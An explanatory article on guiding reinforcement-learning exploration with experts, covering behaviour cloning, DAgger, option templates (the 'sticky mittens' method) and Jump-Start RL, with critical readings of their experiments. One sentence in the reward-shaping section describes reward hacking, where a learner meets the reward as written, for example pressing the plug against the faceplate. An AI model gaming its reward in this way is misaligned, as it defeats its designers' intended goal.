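# Using expert controllers, demonstrations and human interventions to guide exploration in reinforcement learning

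## Why trial and error needs an expert's help

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying things and doing more of what turned out well. A designer defines a numerical score for results, and the program searches for behaviour that scores highly without being given the correct actions. Researchers have trained programs this way to play Go and video games and to control robots.

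Trial and error works badly when an untrained agent almost never succeeds by chance, and it is dangerous when failed attempts do harm. Often something is available that can already do the task or part of it, such as a hand-written control program, a planner, a policy from an earlier project, or a person with a joystick. Any such outside source of useful actions counts as an expert, even if it is far from perfect. Researchers have found several ways to use an expert in training, and these differ considerably in what they require of the expert and in what goes wrong when the expert is poor.

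### The basic concepts

Suppose a robot arm has to push a plug into a socket. At each step, the arm is in some state (where the gripper is, how the plug is tilted, how hard the arm is pressing). An action is a small movement, which leads to a new state and a reward, for example 1 when the plug is in the socket and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The learner is the policy being trained.

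Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard formula for what the learner should maximise, the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The r's are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the learner gains slightly by seating the plug sooner.

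The value function V(s) is a policy's expected return from state s. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it does than the policy's average from the same state. These values are unknown at first, so a neural network called the critic estimates them from experience. After each step, the estimate V(s) moves a little towards r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the new state s′. Value therefore spreads backwards from a success, first to the state just before the goal, then to the state before that, and so on. The policy shifts towards actions with high estimated values.

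Algorithms also differ in whose experience they can use. An on-policy method learns only from actions that the current policy chose. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) explains that such a method empties its store of experience after every update, because the policy that produced the data no longer exists. An off-policy method keeps past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer, draws random samples from it, and discards the oldest entries only when the buffer is full. The actions in the buffer can come from any source, and Murphy lists human demonstrations as one example. Off-policy methods are therefore well suited to learning from an expert, whose experience can go straight into the buffer.

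### A lock with a million combinations

A learner has to try actions whose results it does not yet know. The simplest method is ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. This is somewhat inefficient but still useful when each decision is separate, though it can fail completely in problems that unfold over many steps. The usual example of this failure is a combination lock.

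*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes the lock as a chain of states with two actions in each. The good action moves one link along the chain, the bad action ends the attempt, and the only reward lies at the far end. If the chain has 20 steps, a learner that picks actions at random has a (1/2)²⁰ chance of reaching the reward, or one in 1,048,576. If a physical robot needed ten seconds for each attempt and reset, its first success would take about four months on average. With 30 steps, it would take roughly 340 years. The expected number of attempts grows as 2 to the power H, where H is the horizon, the number of steps in an attempt.

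The learner does not improve on these odds along the way, because until the first success it has nothing to learn from. Every reward so far is zero and every value estimate started at zero, so r + γV(s′) is also zero and the critic's estimates don't change. An attempt that goes wrong at step 1 looks as good as one that goes wrong after nineteen right turns. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) adapts a construction from Koenig and Simmons (1993) to prove that ε-greedy exploration with estimates that start at zero needs at least 2 to the power H attempts in expectation before it first sees the reward.

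Researchers call this kind of reward sparse. It comes only on success, so the learner gets nothing from most attempts. The lock can be made arbitrarily hard. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a "diabolical" version with 100 steps and 10 actions, where random play finds the best reward with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

A learner can open the lock without an expert if it remembers which action ended the attempt in each state and takes the other one next time. It will fail at most 20 times. Foster and Rakhlin prove a general version of this for problems with a finite number of states. If the learner is optimistic, treating untried actions as possibly excellent until experience shows otherwise, its losses grow only polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps.

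This approach depends on knowing what one has already tried. A robot that looks through a camera never sees exactly the same image twice, so it has to estimate its uncertainty, and Uchendu and colleagues point out that such estimates are hard to obtain from neural networks. Foster and Rakhlin write that it remains unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice, and in which domains. They also note that the existing guarantees for policy gradient methods, which are widely used in modern reinforcement learning, require data that already cover the relevant states, and an expert is one way to get that coverage.

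Another option is to reward the learner for partial progress, such as bringing the plug closer to the socket. This often helps, but the designer has to define progress numerically, and designers get this wrong. A reward for closeness might teach the arm to hold the plug against the faceplate. Murphy discusses the general problem, called reward hacking, in which the learner maximises the reward as written without doing what the designer wanted. A reward for success alone is much harder to get wrong, which is a good reason to keep it and find other ways to help the learner.

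### Errors that cannot be undone

A wrong action in the lock example only wastes time, but in many real tasks it causes harm. Trial and error can't avoid this harm, because the learner finds out that an action is bad by taking it. Foster and Rakhlin illustrate the difficulty with a doctor, who learns the effects of only the treatments given.

Exploration adds failures by design. ε-greedy exploration gives every action some probability in every state, including actions that have already led to bad results. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent still picks the action that looks worse 5 per cent of the time. If that action would snap the plug's pins at each of 20 steps, about 64 per cent of attempts would end in broken pins, even after the critic had learned that the action was bad. Designers can lower ε as training goes on, but this doesn't help early attempts, when the policy itself is poor.

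In *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Goecks (2020) writes that robotics had made little use of reinforcement learning because the algorithms needed thousands or millions of samples and could fail catastrophically during training. Training in a simulator prevents real damage to the extent that the simulator matches the real machine. Where it doesn't match, or where no simulator exists, somebody has to keep the learner from making irreversible errors.

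### Copying the expert, and why that falls short

If an expert is available, the obvious approach is to copy it. Behaviour cloning does this by supervised learning. A network is trained on demonstrations (recorded sequences of states and expert actions) to predict the expert's action from the state. Training requires no exploration or reward, and nothing breaks in the process. Mu and Su (2023), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations*, note that practitioners use behaviour cloning widely, even for hard manipulation tasks on real robots.

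Its weakness appears when the copy starts to act. Suppose that the copy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits (this ε is an error rate, not the exploration probability above). Ordinary supervised learning would lead us to expect about Tε mistakes over T steps. But the first mistake takes the copy slightly off the expert's path, to a state that is rare or absent in the demonstrations. There the copy is more likely to err again, which takes it further off. In the worst case it does everything wrong for the rest of the attempt. A first slip can occur at any of the T steps, each time with probability about ε, and can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of extra bad steps can reach T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state this bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and add that it is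 tight, meaning that problems exist in which a copy does this badly. For an attempt of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows 10 bad steps, whereas Tε is only 0.1.

More demonstrations of the same kind do not necessarily help. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart round a floating track in the racing game Super Tux Kart, then trained a simple linear policy to imitate the person from the game images. The kart kept falling off under the policy's control, and extra laps from the person made no difference because they were nearly identical and none showed how to get back from the edge. The same problem arose in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a near-optimal planner with access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the training data had no examples of Mario standing right against one. Under the learned policy,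 Mario sometimes ended up in that position and stayed there.

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), changes which states the expert labels. In the first round the expert acts and a network learns to copy it, as before. In every later round the learner acts, and the expert labels each state the learner reached with the action it would have taken there. The network then trains again on these labels and all the earlier data. After some rounds the data include states at the edge of the track and the foot of the obstacle, with the expert's actions for recovering from them. In the kart game, with one lap per round, the learner almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

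In theory, DAgger's advantage depends on whether the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. Let u be the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's extra cost is then about uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the states that the learner itself visits. If the expert can repair a mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows in proportion to the task length T instead of T². If the mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. DAgger therefore offers little protection against irreversible mistakes, and it even requires the half-trained learner to act and make mistakes in order to collect the labels. This was acceptable in the kart game because the game put the kart back on the track after each fall.

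Ross and colleagues also tried letting the expert choose some actions in later rounds, with a probability that shrinks each round. In the Mario game, where a stage is about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, halving the expert's share each round gave an average distance of 3,030, against 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round. This small improvement probably occurred because the expert sometimes freed Mario from an obstacle, which made the data more varied. Keeping the expert's share high for longer (multiplying it by 0.9 each round) clearly slowed learning, and performance was still rising when the experiment ended after 20 rounds.

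Plain copying and DAgger both train the learner to agree with the expert, without using the reward. If the expert inserts the plug slowly, a perfect copy inserts it slowly too. Mu and Su state that a pure imitator cannot outperform its demonstrator, and they describe the common remedy of copying first and then continuing with reinforcement learning. The Go program AlphaGo began with a network that cloned human moves, then improved by trial and error. A learner needs trial and error to surpass its expert, so the practical problem is how to keep it while the expert deals with the rare rewards and the dangerous errors.

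### Where an expert can enter training

The plug-in-socket task has room for an expert at five points, and each asks for a different kind of competence.

The expert can decide which states the learner reaches. A hand-written controller that cannot insert a plug can still carry it to a few millimetres above the socket, and the learner practises from there, where even clumsy movements sometimes succeed. On the combination lock, starting one step before the end raises the chance of success from one in a million to one in two. The method of Uchendu and colleagues gradually moves the starting point backwards.

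An expert controller can also choose some of the actions during an attempt, as in DAgger's mixed rounds. It might choose every third movement, or the movements for which the learner's own estimates are worst. A learner with a replay buffer can train on the results of both its own actions and the expert's. The quality of the expert's actions matters directly here, because they determine how the attempt goes.

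The expert may also be absent during training and contribute only through the data and the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For example, fifty recorded insertions can be stored in the replay buffer with the learner's own attempts, or an extra term in the loss can penalise the policy for straying from the recorded behaviour. Mu and Su list further uses of demonstrations during online training, including as a reference to follow and as a source of a curriculum.

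A person can guide the learner by watching the robot and taking over when it gets into trouble. If a plug catches on the rim of a socket, for example, the person uses a joystick to free the plug and then hands control back. This provides good actions for exactly the states in which the learner is weak, and the timing of the takeover indicates that the learner's preceding actions were probably bad. Goecks found that, in simulated drone flights, learning from both demonstrations and interventions was faster and needed less data than conventional supervised learning. Interventions do, however, require a person to watch the robot continuously.

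The veto requires the least knowledge of the task. A safety filter checks each proposed movement and blocks any that would press the plug harder than the pins can bear. The filter doesn't have to be able to insert the plug, as long as it detects harmful movements before the arm makes them.

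## The sticky-mittens method: using a skill before learning it

A three-month-old infant cannot yet grasp a toy, so it has little chance to find out what grasping is good for. In 2002, the psychologists Needham and colleagues gave infants of about this age mittens covered in Velcro loops and light toys covered in Velcro hooks, so that a toy stuck to the hand on contact. Parents ran the play sessions for ten minutes a day over two weeks. In a test afterwards, these infants reached for objects an average of seven times in four minutes, compared with five times for infants without the training.

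*Exploring with Sticky Mittens* (Dutta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. The learner can request the result of a skill it has not learned yet, much as the mittens gave infants the result of a grasp. It uses these requests to plan the whole task, and only then learns the skills the plan requires.

The evidence from infants is weaker than this use of it suggests. Dutta and colleagues write that infants who have worn the mittens learn to grasp significantly faster, and they cite *The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) for the experiment. But that review of 17 follow-up studies finds only weak support for an effect on reaching and grasping. Five studies had measured the effect on separately recruited infants. Two found an immediate gain, one found a gain two months later on a different measure, and two found none. In one of the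 studies that found a gain, the mittens group spent 12 per cent of the time reaching before any training, against 5 per cent for the comparison group, which makes its later rise to 30 per cent hard to interpret. In one of the studies that found none, infants who wore non-sticky mittens reached more afterwards than infants who wore sticky ones.

A larger study did not find the effect. In *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 96 Swedish infants to use the mittens, to watch a parent move the toys, or to receive no training. Over two weeks, all three groups came to reach more often, but the mittens group improved no more than the others. Libertus had also co-written earlier studies that reported a benefit. The team lists several reasons for caution, including that the infants were about two weeks older than those in some earlier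 samples and that the researchers watched only a few of the training sessions. They also call for a replication.

The mittens do seem to help infants understand what another person is reaching for. Van den Berg and Gredebäck count six independent studies that found this effect, and they consider it robust. This is arguably closer to what the algorithm is meant to achieve, since its learner first finds out what a skill is for. The evidence for the algorithm comes from its own experiments and does not depend on the infant studies being right.

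### Options and option templates

The method builds on the option, a concept that Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999. An option is a skill that a learner can choose as if it were a single action. It has three parts, written (I, T, π). I is the set of states in which the option can start, T gives the probability of stopping in each state, and π is the policy that picks the actions in between. For the plug-in-socket task, an option might be "carry the plug to the socket". It can start whenever the gripper holds the plug, its policy moves the arm, and it stops when the plug is above the socket. A higher-level policy chooses an option, then chooses another when that one stops.

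The learner estimates the value of options almost as it does for single actions. When option o starts in state s and stops k steps later in state s′, the update is

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r_c + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Here r_c is the discounted reward collected during the k steps, the maximum is over the options o′ available in s′, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The only real change from the ordinary rule is that k steps count as one, so a single update can pass value back across a whole option instead of one state at a time.

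An option template keeps I and T but has no policy. In its place is P, a probability distribution over the states in which the skill would end. When the learner calls a template in a suitable state, it lands in a state drawn from P, as if it had just performed the skill. Dutta and colleagues call this teleportation. Their termination rule has the form

T = F(s) or k > k*

where F(s) is 1 if the state meets the subgoal (the plug is above the socket) and 0 otherwise, and k* is a time limit. A designer who writes a template thus has to know where a skill starts and how to recognise that it has succeeded. For the definition alone, nobody has to know how to perform it.

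The combination lock from the previous section shows how many attempts this method can save. Suppose we divide the 20-step chain into four pieces of five steps, and at the start of each piece the learner can choose between a template that completes the piece and one that ends the attempt. If it chooses at random, it reaches the reward once in 2⁴ = 16 attempts on average. The learner then has to learn to complete each piece itself. With a reward at the end of each piece, random play completes a given piece once in 2⁵ = 32 attempts on average. The template choices and the four pieces therefore take an average of 16 + 4 × 32 = 144 attempts to each succeed once, instead of about a million for the whole chain.

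Most of this saving comes from the designer's work in dividing the task into pieces and rewarding each one. A learner that mastered the pieces before combining them would also benefit from this division. Templates have a further advantage when the designer offers many skills but only a few matter, because the learner can find out which ones matter before learning any of them.

### Learning the plan before the skills

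In most earlier methods with options, the learner first acquires the skills and then learns when to use them. Dutta and colleagues point out that while a skill is being learned, nobody knows in which states the eventual plan will call it, so the skill has to work from almost anywhere to be useful. A robot would have to practise grasping blocks in every position, including many that the plan never requires.

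The method works from the top down. The designer arranges the templates in levels, with the longest skills at the top, and the first algorithm moves down through them. At level 1, the learner trains on the real task with the real reward, choosing among the longest templates, which produces a plan. At level 2, for each level 1 template, it learns a policy that achieves the same result with the shorter level 2 templates. The reward F is 1 when the learner meets the subgoal, and each try may last at most k* steps. This repeats at each lower level until only basic actions remain.

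The second algorithm trains a single skill, and its main purpose is to start practice only in states that the top-level plan actually produces. Suppose the robot is learning to grasp. Each attempt begins at the start of the whole task and follows the plan. If the plan calls a skill that the robot has already learned, that skill's policy takes control. If it calls a skill that is still only a template, teleportation supplies the result. When it calls the grasp, the half-trained grasping policy acts and learns from the outcome, and the attempt continues from wherever that leaves the robot. Training on the skill stops once its average reward exceeds a threshold 1 − δ, or after a maximum number of attempts.

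The method relies on an assumption that the paper calls realizability. For every template at one level, there must be a policy that uses only the choices of the next level down and reaches the subgoal from any permitted starting state with probability at least 1 − δ. This assumption would fail if, for example, a designer wrote a template for putting a plug with bent pins into the socket. The learner would build a plan around the template and discover only later that no sequence of movements can insert the plug. The first algorithm passes through the levels once and has no step for revising the plan.

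Realizability also leaves two smaller gaps. It requires the learned skill to reach the subgoal, but not to end in the same distribution of states P that the template used. A plan trained with upright plugs may then receive tilted ones. Small failure rates also compound. If a task needs five skills in a row and each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, all five succeed only 59 per cent of the time, even though the plan looked perfect with the templates.

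### Getting a gem

The first experiment uses Craft, a simple two-dimensional world modelled on the game Minecraft. The agent moves on a 12 by 12 grid containing raw materials, workshops and obstacles. It has five basic actions, four for moving and one for using whatever is in a neighbouring cell. It sees only its inventory and the 5 by 5 cells around it. In the hardest task, it has to obtain a gem, which requires breaking stone with an axe. It makes the axe from a stick and iron, and the stick from wood. It gets a reward of 1 for the gem and nothing for the earlier steps.

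| Level | Subtask | What the learner can call for, besides the five basic actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get the gem | An axe |
| 2 | Make an axe | A stick, iron |
| 3 | Make a stick | Wood |
| 3 | Get iron | Nothing |
| 4 | Get wood | Nothing |

At level 1, the learner can get an axe by requesting it. It still has to walk to the stone, break it and take the gem using basic actions, but this sequence is short enough for random exploration to succeed occasionally. After some successes, the learner learns that having an axe is valuable.

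At level 2, the agent runs the plan from level 1 again. When the plan calls for an axe, the axe-making policy takes control in the agent's current cell. This policy can request a stick and iron, and must learn that both are needed at the workbench. It is rewarded when the agent holds an axe. At level 3, a request for a stick starts the stick-making policy, which can request wood and must learn to use the anvil, while a request for iron starts a policy that has to walk to the iron and pick it up. At level 4, the agent collects wood in the same way. No templates are left by then, and the agent can carry out the whole chain with the five basic actions.

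A call for an axe takes no time in this world, so the learner might learn to prefer calls to short walks. Dutta and colleagues correct for this with the discount factor. They multiply future rewards by 0.99 after a basic action and by 0.99ᵈ after a call, where d is the estimated number of steps the task will take (between 40 and 100 here). At d = 100 the factor is 0.37. The designer has to guess d because nobody has yet seen the learner perform the skill.

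Averaged over ten runs, the learner needed 12,826 episodes (attempts) for the gem task, counting those spent on all the subtasks. The curriculum method of Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) needed more than 3 million. A second task, which requires a bridge to reach gold, took the learner 10,516 episodes and the curriculum method more than 2.65 million. In both cases, the curriculum method needed well over 200 times as many episodes. Learning to make an axe, including all the subtasks below it, took 11,283 of the 12,826 episodes in the gem task, so learning the plan for using the axe took only about 1,500.

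However, the template learner gets more help. Andreas and colleagues' learner gets a "policy sketch", which lists the subtasks in order, for example make a stick, get iron, use the workbench. The template learner also gets a test of whether each subtask is complete, which serves as a reward, and is given the subtasks' results until it can produce them itself. This extra help probably explains much of the difference.

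Dutta and colleagues tested the order of learning more directly by running option-value iteration, a standard bottom-up method, on the same hierarchy in Craft. The template learner earned a higher average reward at every level, though the curves were fairly close at level 2. They explain that a bottom-up learner builds each new level on skills that sometimes fail, and these failures disrupt training at the higher level, whereas templates never fail. This is plausible, but it also means that the two curves for the top level measure different things. The template learner's curve comes from a stage when templates still supply axes without fail, while the bottom-up learner has to make its own.

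### Stacking blocks

In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm must stack three or four coloured blocks in a given order, starting from random positions. It gets a reward for each block in its proper place. The level 1 templates are "place block 1 at its goal", "place block 2 at its goal" and so on. At level 2, placing a block breaks down into reaching it, picking it up and carrying it to the goal, and then releasing it and lifting the gripper. Doing nothing is also an option.

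The simulator cannot make a block appear on the stack, so Dutta and colleagues implemented the templates with feedback controllers, short programs that steer the arm according to its current state. The learner sees only the state in which a controller finishes. Learning stops at these level 2 controllers, so the learner never has to work out how to move the arm, and the finished system still needs the controllers for every movement. This differs from the paper's definition of the method, which requires a final policy that does not depend on templates. The final policy in the Craft experiment met that requirement.

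The template learner needed 450,000 steps for three blocks and 600,000 for four, averaged over five runs. A method by Nair and colleagues (2017) that learns from demonstrations needed at least 350 million and 800 million, roughly 800 to 1,300 times as many. But Nair and colleagues' learner had no working controllers to choose from. Dutta and colleagues also gave their own learner demonstrations, and they don't report how it does without them. The ratio therefore reflects the combined value of working controllers, demonstrations and the hierarchy.

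The paper also does not state whether its step totals include the movements a controller makes inside a template. If they do not, the true numbers could be much larger, since a level 1 template may run for up to 80 steps. In the worst case, 450,000 calls would amount to 36 million movements, and the advantage over the demonstration method would shrink to about tenfold. The training settings suggest that the totals probably do include these movements. For three blocks, the network trains once every 1,500 steps, which is ten full attempts of 150 steps, and its replay buffer holds 100 transitions. At about nine controller calls per attempt, ten attempts would nearly fill that buffer, whereas 1,500 separate calls would be fifteen times its capacity.

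A fairer comparison gives a second learner the same level 2 controllers but no level 1. After twice as many steps, it earned only a third of the full reward, because it put the bottom block in place but never learned to stack. Rough arithmetic shows why. Placing three blocks takes nine controller calls in the right order, and with about ten controllers to choose from, random choice gets all nine right once in a billion tries. With two levels, the learner has to pick three blocks in order (once in 27 tries) and then, for each block, make three correct calls, each from four possibilities (once in 64). The comparison is good evidence that the upper level helps, but it doesn't test top-down against bottom-up learning, because the second learner had no hierarchy.

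Dutta and colleagues also tried Levy and colleagues' Hindsight Actor-Critic, which learns several levels of a hierarchy. It reached an average reward of 0.138 after 6.7 million steps, while the template learner reached 1 after 450,000. They counted only the top-level learning time for Hindsight Actor-Critic, which favors it, but again only the template learner had hand-written controllers at the bottom level. On the project's web page, Dutta, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) claim a thousandfold improvement over both bottom-up learning and the other baselines in this task. Only the comparison with the demonstration method supports a figure of that size. The learner without an upper level ran for twice as long as the template learner, and Hindsight Actor-Critic for about fifteen times as long.

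### Football

The third experiment uses Google Research Football, a simulated eleven-a-side game with built-in opponents that have three difficulty settings. The learner gets a reward of 1 for each goal. At level 1 it chooses between "attack and score goals" and "defend". At level 2, attacking breaks down into keeping possession, charging at the goal and shooting.

Hand-written programs play the game, as in block stacking, and the learner decides which program to run and when. The programs encode a fair amount of football knowledge. The possession program looks for a free direction ahead of the player with the ball. If it finds none, it passes to the teammate with the fewest opponents nearby who could intercept. The defending program copies the game's built-in play.

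Dutta and colleagues compare their result with two agents that Kurach and colleagues published along with the game in 2019. One uses IMPALA, which collects experience on many machines at once. The other uses DQN (a deep Q-network), which trains a neural network to estimate Q. The template learner also uses DQN. The figures are average goal differences per game, with standard deviations.

| Learner | Steps | Easy | Medium | Hard |
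|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option templates, 11 players | 2.1 million | 5.79 ± 0.92 | 3.0 ± 0.71 | 2.0 ± 0.18 |
| Same programs, no upper level, 11 players | 4.2 million | 1.2 ± 0.22 | 0.8 ± 0.33 | 0.26 ± 0.1 |
| IMPALA, 1 player | 500 million | 5.14 ± 2.88 | −0.36 ± 0.11 | −0.47 ± 0.48 |
| DQN, 1 player | 500 million | 8.16 ± 1.05 | 2.01 ± 0.27 | 0.27 ± 0.56 |

The template learner did best at the medium and hard levels, with less than a two-hundredth of the steps. At the easy level, the DQN agent's winning margin was over two goals per game larger than the template learner's. Dutta and colleagues describe the easy-level results as similar, but the template learner's result was close only to IMPALA's.

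The step counts also need care, because 500 million steps is the full length of Kurach and colleagues' training runs, and the table does not show when their agents first reached a given score. On the easy level, DQN may have passed 5.79 goals long before the end. On the hard level, neither agent got near 2.0 goals, so the true ratio there could be larger than the table suggests.

Kurach and colleagues' agents controlled one player, while the template learner controlled eleven. Dutta and colleagues argue that this made their task significantly harder, because eleven players have far more possible joint actions than one. That would be true if their learner picked the actions itself, but it picks among a handful of programs that control the eleven players. The single-player agents had to start with basic actions and learn when to run, pass and shoot.

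The evidence suggests that learning improves on what the hand-written programs achieve by themselves. Dutta and colleagues report, without giving figures, that simply combining the attacking and defending programs gives worse results than either their method or the learner without an upper level. That learner had the same programs and twice as many steps as their method, but scored 1.2 on the easy level against their method's 5.79. As with the blocks, this comparison is the most informative one in the table, and it clearly favours the upper level.

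### Teleportation on a real robot

A real robot can't jump to the end of a skill. In their conference slides, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) concede that the template is "sometimes inelegant in practice", and they offer three workarounds. The simplest is to train in simulation, where a programmer can often move objects at will, and then put the finished policy on the robot. Another is to make the skill easier with a temporary aid, such as Velcro on the gripper and the blocks, which would directly copy the infants' mittens. The last is to use a hand-written controller that achieves the subgoal slowly or clumsily, as in the stacking and football experiments. All three experiments ran in simulation, so how well any of these workarounds would work on hardware is still unknown.

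The expert has to do much more when a controller replaces teleportation. A template only needs to describe success, but a controller has to achieve it from the states in which the plan calls it. In the plug example, a designer could easily write a controller that carries the plug to the socket. If nobody can write one that inserts it, the "insert" template has no implementation, and the designer needs an aid such as a wider socket. The learner would later have to manage with the real, tighter socket.

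The controllers do not have to be good in every respect. Dutta and colleagues state that the learned policies are significantly better than the hand-written ones used to train them, and the football result for the combined programs is consistent with this. But they did not vary the quality of the experts, for example by using a template that fails half the time, a subgoal that doesn't help, or a hierarchy with a missing skill, so the paper provides little evidence about what happens when the expert is weak or wrong.

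The method does save human labour during training, because people design the hierarchy at the beginning and can then leave.

The paper does not measure safety. It reports episodes, steps, rewards and goals, but not collisions or broken parts. Fewer attempts mean fewer chances for an accident, and a reliable controller may prevent accidents while the robot learns the plan. But the robot then learns the skills themselves by ordinary trial and error. After learning where the plug belongs, it still has to learn how hard to press, and neither algorithm stops it from pressing too hard.

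Later tests of the method by other groups are hard to find. Slides by Sridhar and colleagues preview one extension of the idea, using a Pac-Man game as the example. The expert supplies a simple program that picks a move from the positions of the player and the goal, and a neural network learns to extract these positions from the image. After 50 training episodes, the combination succeeded in 99.4 per cent of test games, against 84.9 per cent for a purely neural DQN after 50,000 episodes. As in the original method, the learner relies on the expert for one part of the task while it learns another.

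## Letting the expert begin each attempt

The sticky-mittens method needs a designer who can divide a task into skills and recognise when each one is complete. Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, which Uchendu and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs only an expert that can act. The expert performs the first part of each attempt and the learner finishes it. At first the learner takes over close to the goal, then earlier and earlier as it improves, until it performs the whole task alone.

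### How the handover moves

The expert in this method, known as the guide, stays the same throughout training. It can be any kind of policy that does better than random actions. Training goes as follows:

1. Run the guide alone and measure how many steps it takes on average to solve the task. This sets the starting value of h, the number of steps for which the guide acts.
2. In each attempt, let the guide act for h steps and the learner for the rest.
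3. Train the learner on the results with an ordinary reinforcement learning method.
4. Test the guide and learner together at regular intervals. Once their performance passes a threshold, lower h and go back to step 2. At h = 0 the learner works alone.

Suppose a controller takes 50 steps to insert a plug, and the designer chooses ten stages. The learner practises the last five steps, then the last ten, and so on. Each time h falls, the learner has only five unfamiliar steps to master before it reaches states it can already handle.

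In the experiments, training moved to the next stage when the average of the last few tests came within a set margin of the best earlier average. If the margin is too wide, the learner may move on before it has mastered a stage. Uchendu and colleagues tried several margins on a large maze. A margin of 15 per cent gave scores between 47 and 60, while margins of 0 and 5 per cent gave scores between 51 and 80. Each score came from a single training run, so this is weak evidence.

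A variant called random switching draws h at random for every attempt, with no stages or threshold. The learner therefore practises the end, middle and beginning of the task from the start of training.

### Why copying the guide into the learner can fail

If the guide is a neural network, an obvious shortcut is to copy it into the learner and continue training from there. This often works for methods that adjust a policy directly from its returns. It generally fails for actor-critic methods because the guide comes without a critic. The critic therefore starts with arbitrary estimates, and the policy (the actor) shifts towards whatever actions the critic rates highly.

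Suppose the copied policy lowers the plug gently, but the new critic happens to give pressing hard a higher value. The policy shifts towards pressing hard before the critic has trained on enough results to correct its estimate. Uchendu and colleagues demonstrated this effect by training an actor-critic learner to a medium level, replacing its critic with an untrained one and continuing the training. Performance fell as the learner lost the good policy it had started with.

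One remedy is to keep the copied policy fixed for a while and train the critic on the results of its actions. Uchendu and colleagues did this for 100,000 steps to get a stronger baseline. But a critic needs both good and bad examples to learn to distinguish between actions, and a competent policy mostly produces good ones. Jump-starting keeps the guide separate from the learner, so a bad critic can worsen the learner's part of an attempt but can't change the guide.

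### Opening the lock from the far end

The 20-step combination lock, which random play takes about a million attempts to solve, becomes easy with a guide that can reach the later links. Suppose the guide always chooses correctly. With h = 19, the learner makes only the last choice and finds the right action in two attempts on average. With h = 18, it already has the right action for link 20 and only has to find the one for link 19, which again takes two attempts on average. All 20 stages take about 40 attempts if the learner repeats whatever worked. For a lock of length H, the number of attempts grows in proportion to H, and the number of steps grows at most in proportion to H².

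The guide doesn't have to be this good. If it chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time at each link, it opens the lock by itself in only 12 per cent of attempts. It reaches the last link in 13.5 per cent, so the learner needs about 15 attempts for its first success. Later stages take fewer attempts because the guide acts for fewer steps, and after about 130 attempts in total the learner can open the lock every time.

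However, the method doesn't help the learner if the guide chooses at random, because such a guide reaches the last link only once in 524,288 attempts.

### The coverage assumption

These examples suggest that what matters is how often the guide reaches the states that the learner needs. Uchendu and colleagues make this precise. Let d*ₕ(s) be the probability that an optimal policy is in state s at step h, and let dᵍₕ(s) be the same probability for the guide. They assume that there is a number C such that

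d*ₕ(s) / dᵍₕ(s) ≤ C for every state s and every step h

Two states count as the same if they match on the features relevant to choosing an action. On the lock, C is 1 for the perfect guide, about 7.4 for the 90 per cent guide and 524,288 for the random guide.

Under this assumption, a simplified version of the method with ε-greedy exploration produces a policy whose expected return falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

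C · H^(7/3) · (SA/T)^(1/3)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of attempts. The simplified version works backwards from the last step. At each stage, the learner changes its action at one step only, and its behaviour afterwards stays fixed.

The proof starts from the fact that a policy's total shortfall is the sum, over all steps, of the reward lost through its choice at that step in the states that an optimal policy visits. Training reduces this loss in the states that the guide visits. No state is more than C times as common under the optimal policy as under the guide, so the loss in the optimal policy's states is at most C times as large. Each stage is a problem with a single decision, for which ε-greedy exploration has a known guarantee, and adding up the H stages gives the bound.

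The main result is that the bound contains no term like 2 to the power H. However, the bound is too loose to predict how many attempts a real task will take. To keep the shortfall below a fixed level, T has to grow with C³H⁷. For a 20-step task, H⁷ is 1.28 billion, far more than the million attempts random play needs on the lock. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for comparing how the two approaches scale as tasks get longer. It also doesn't cover the method used in the experiments, where the learner updates its behaviour at all the steps after the handover. Uchendu and colleagues conjecture that this version still works when the coverage assumption holds only in part.

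### Poor actions and missing states

The assumption concerns only the states the guide visits, so a guide can choose poor actions and still satisfy it. A guide that gets the first 19 links right but always fails at the last one never opens the lock. Yet it has C = 1, and the learner needs the same 40 attempts as with a perfect guide. Likewise, a controller that carries a plug to the socket and then drops it could be an excellent guide. Theories of learning from recorded data usually make the stronger assumption that the data include the good actions as well as the good states.

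This gives the guide more freedom in some tasks than in others. On the lock, only correct actions lead to the later links, so a guide with good coverage must choose correctly most of the time. A robot arm can usually reach the socket by many routes, including inefficient ones. However, the formal condition compares visits at the same step, so a guide that reaches the socket at step 60 fails it if an optimal policy arrives at step 15 and finishes long before step 60. In practice, a late arrival may still give the learner a good place to start.

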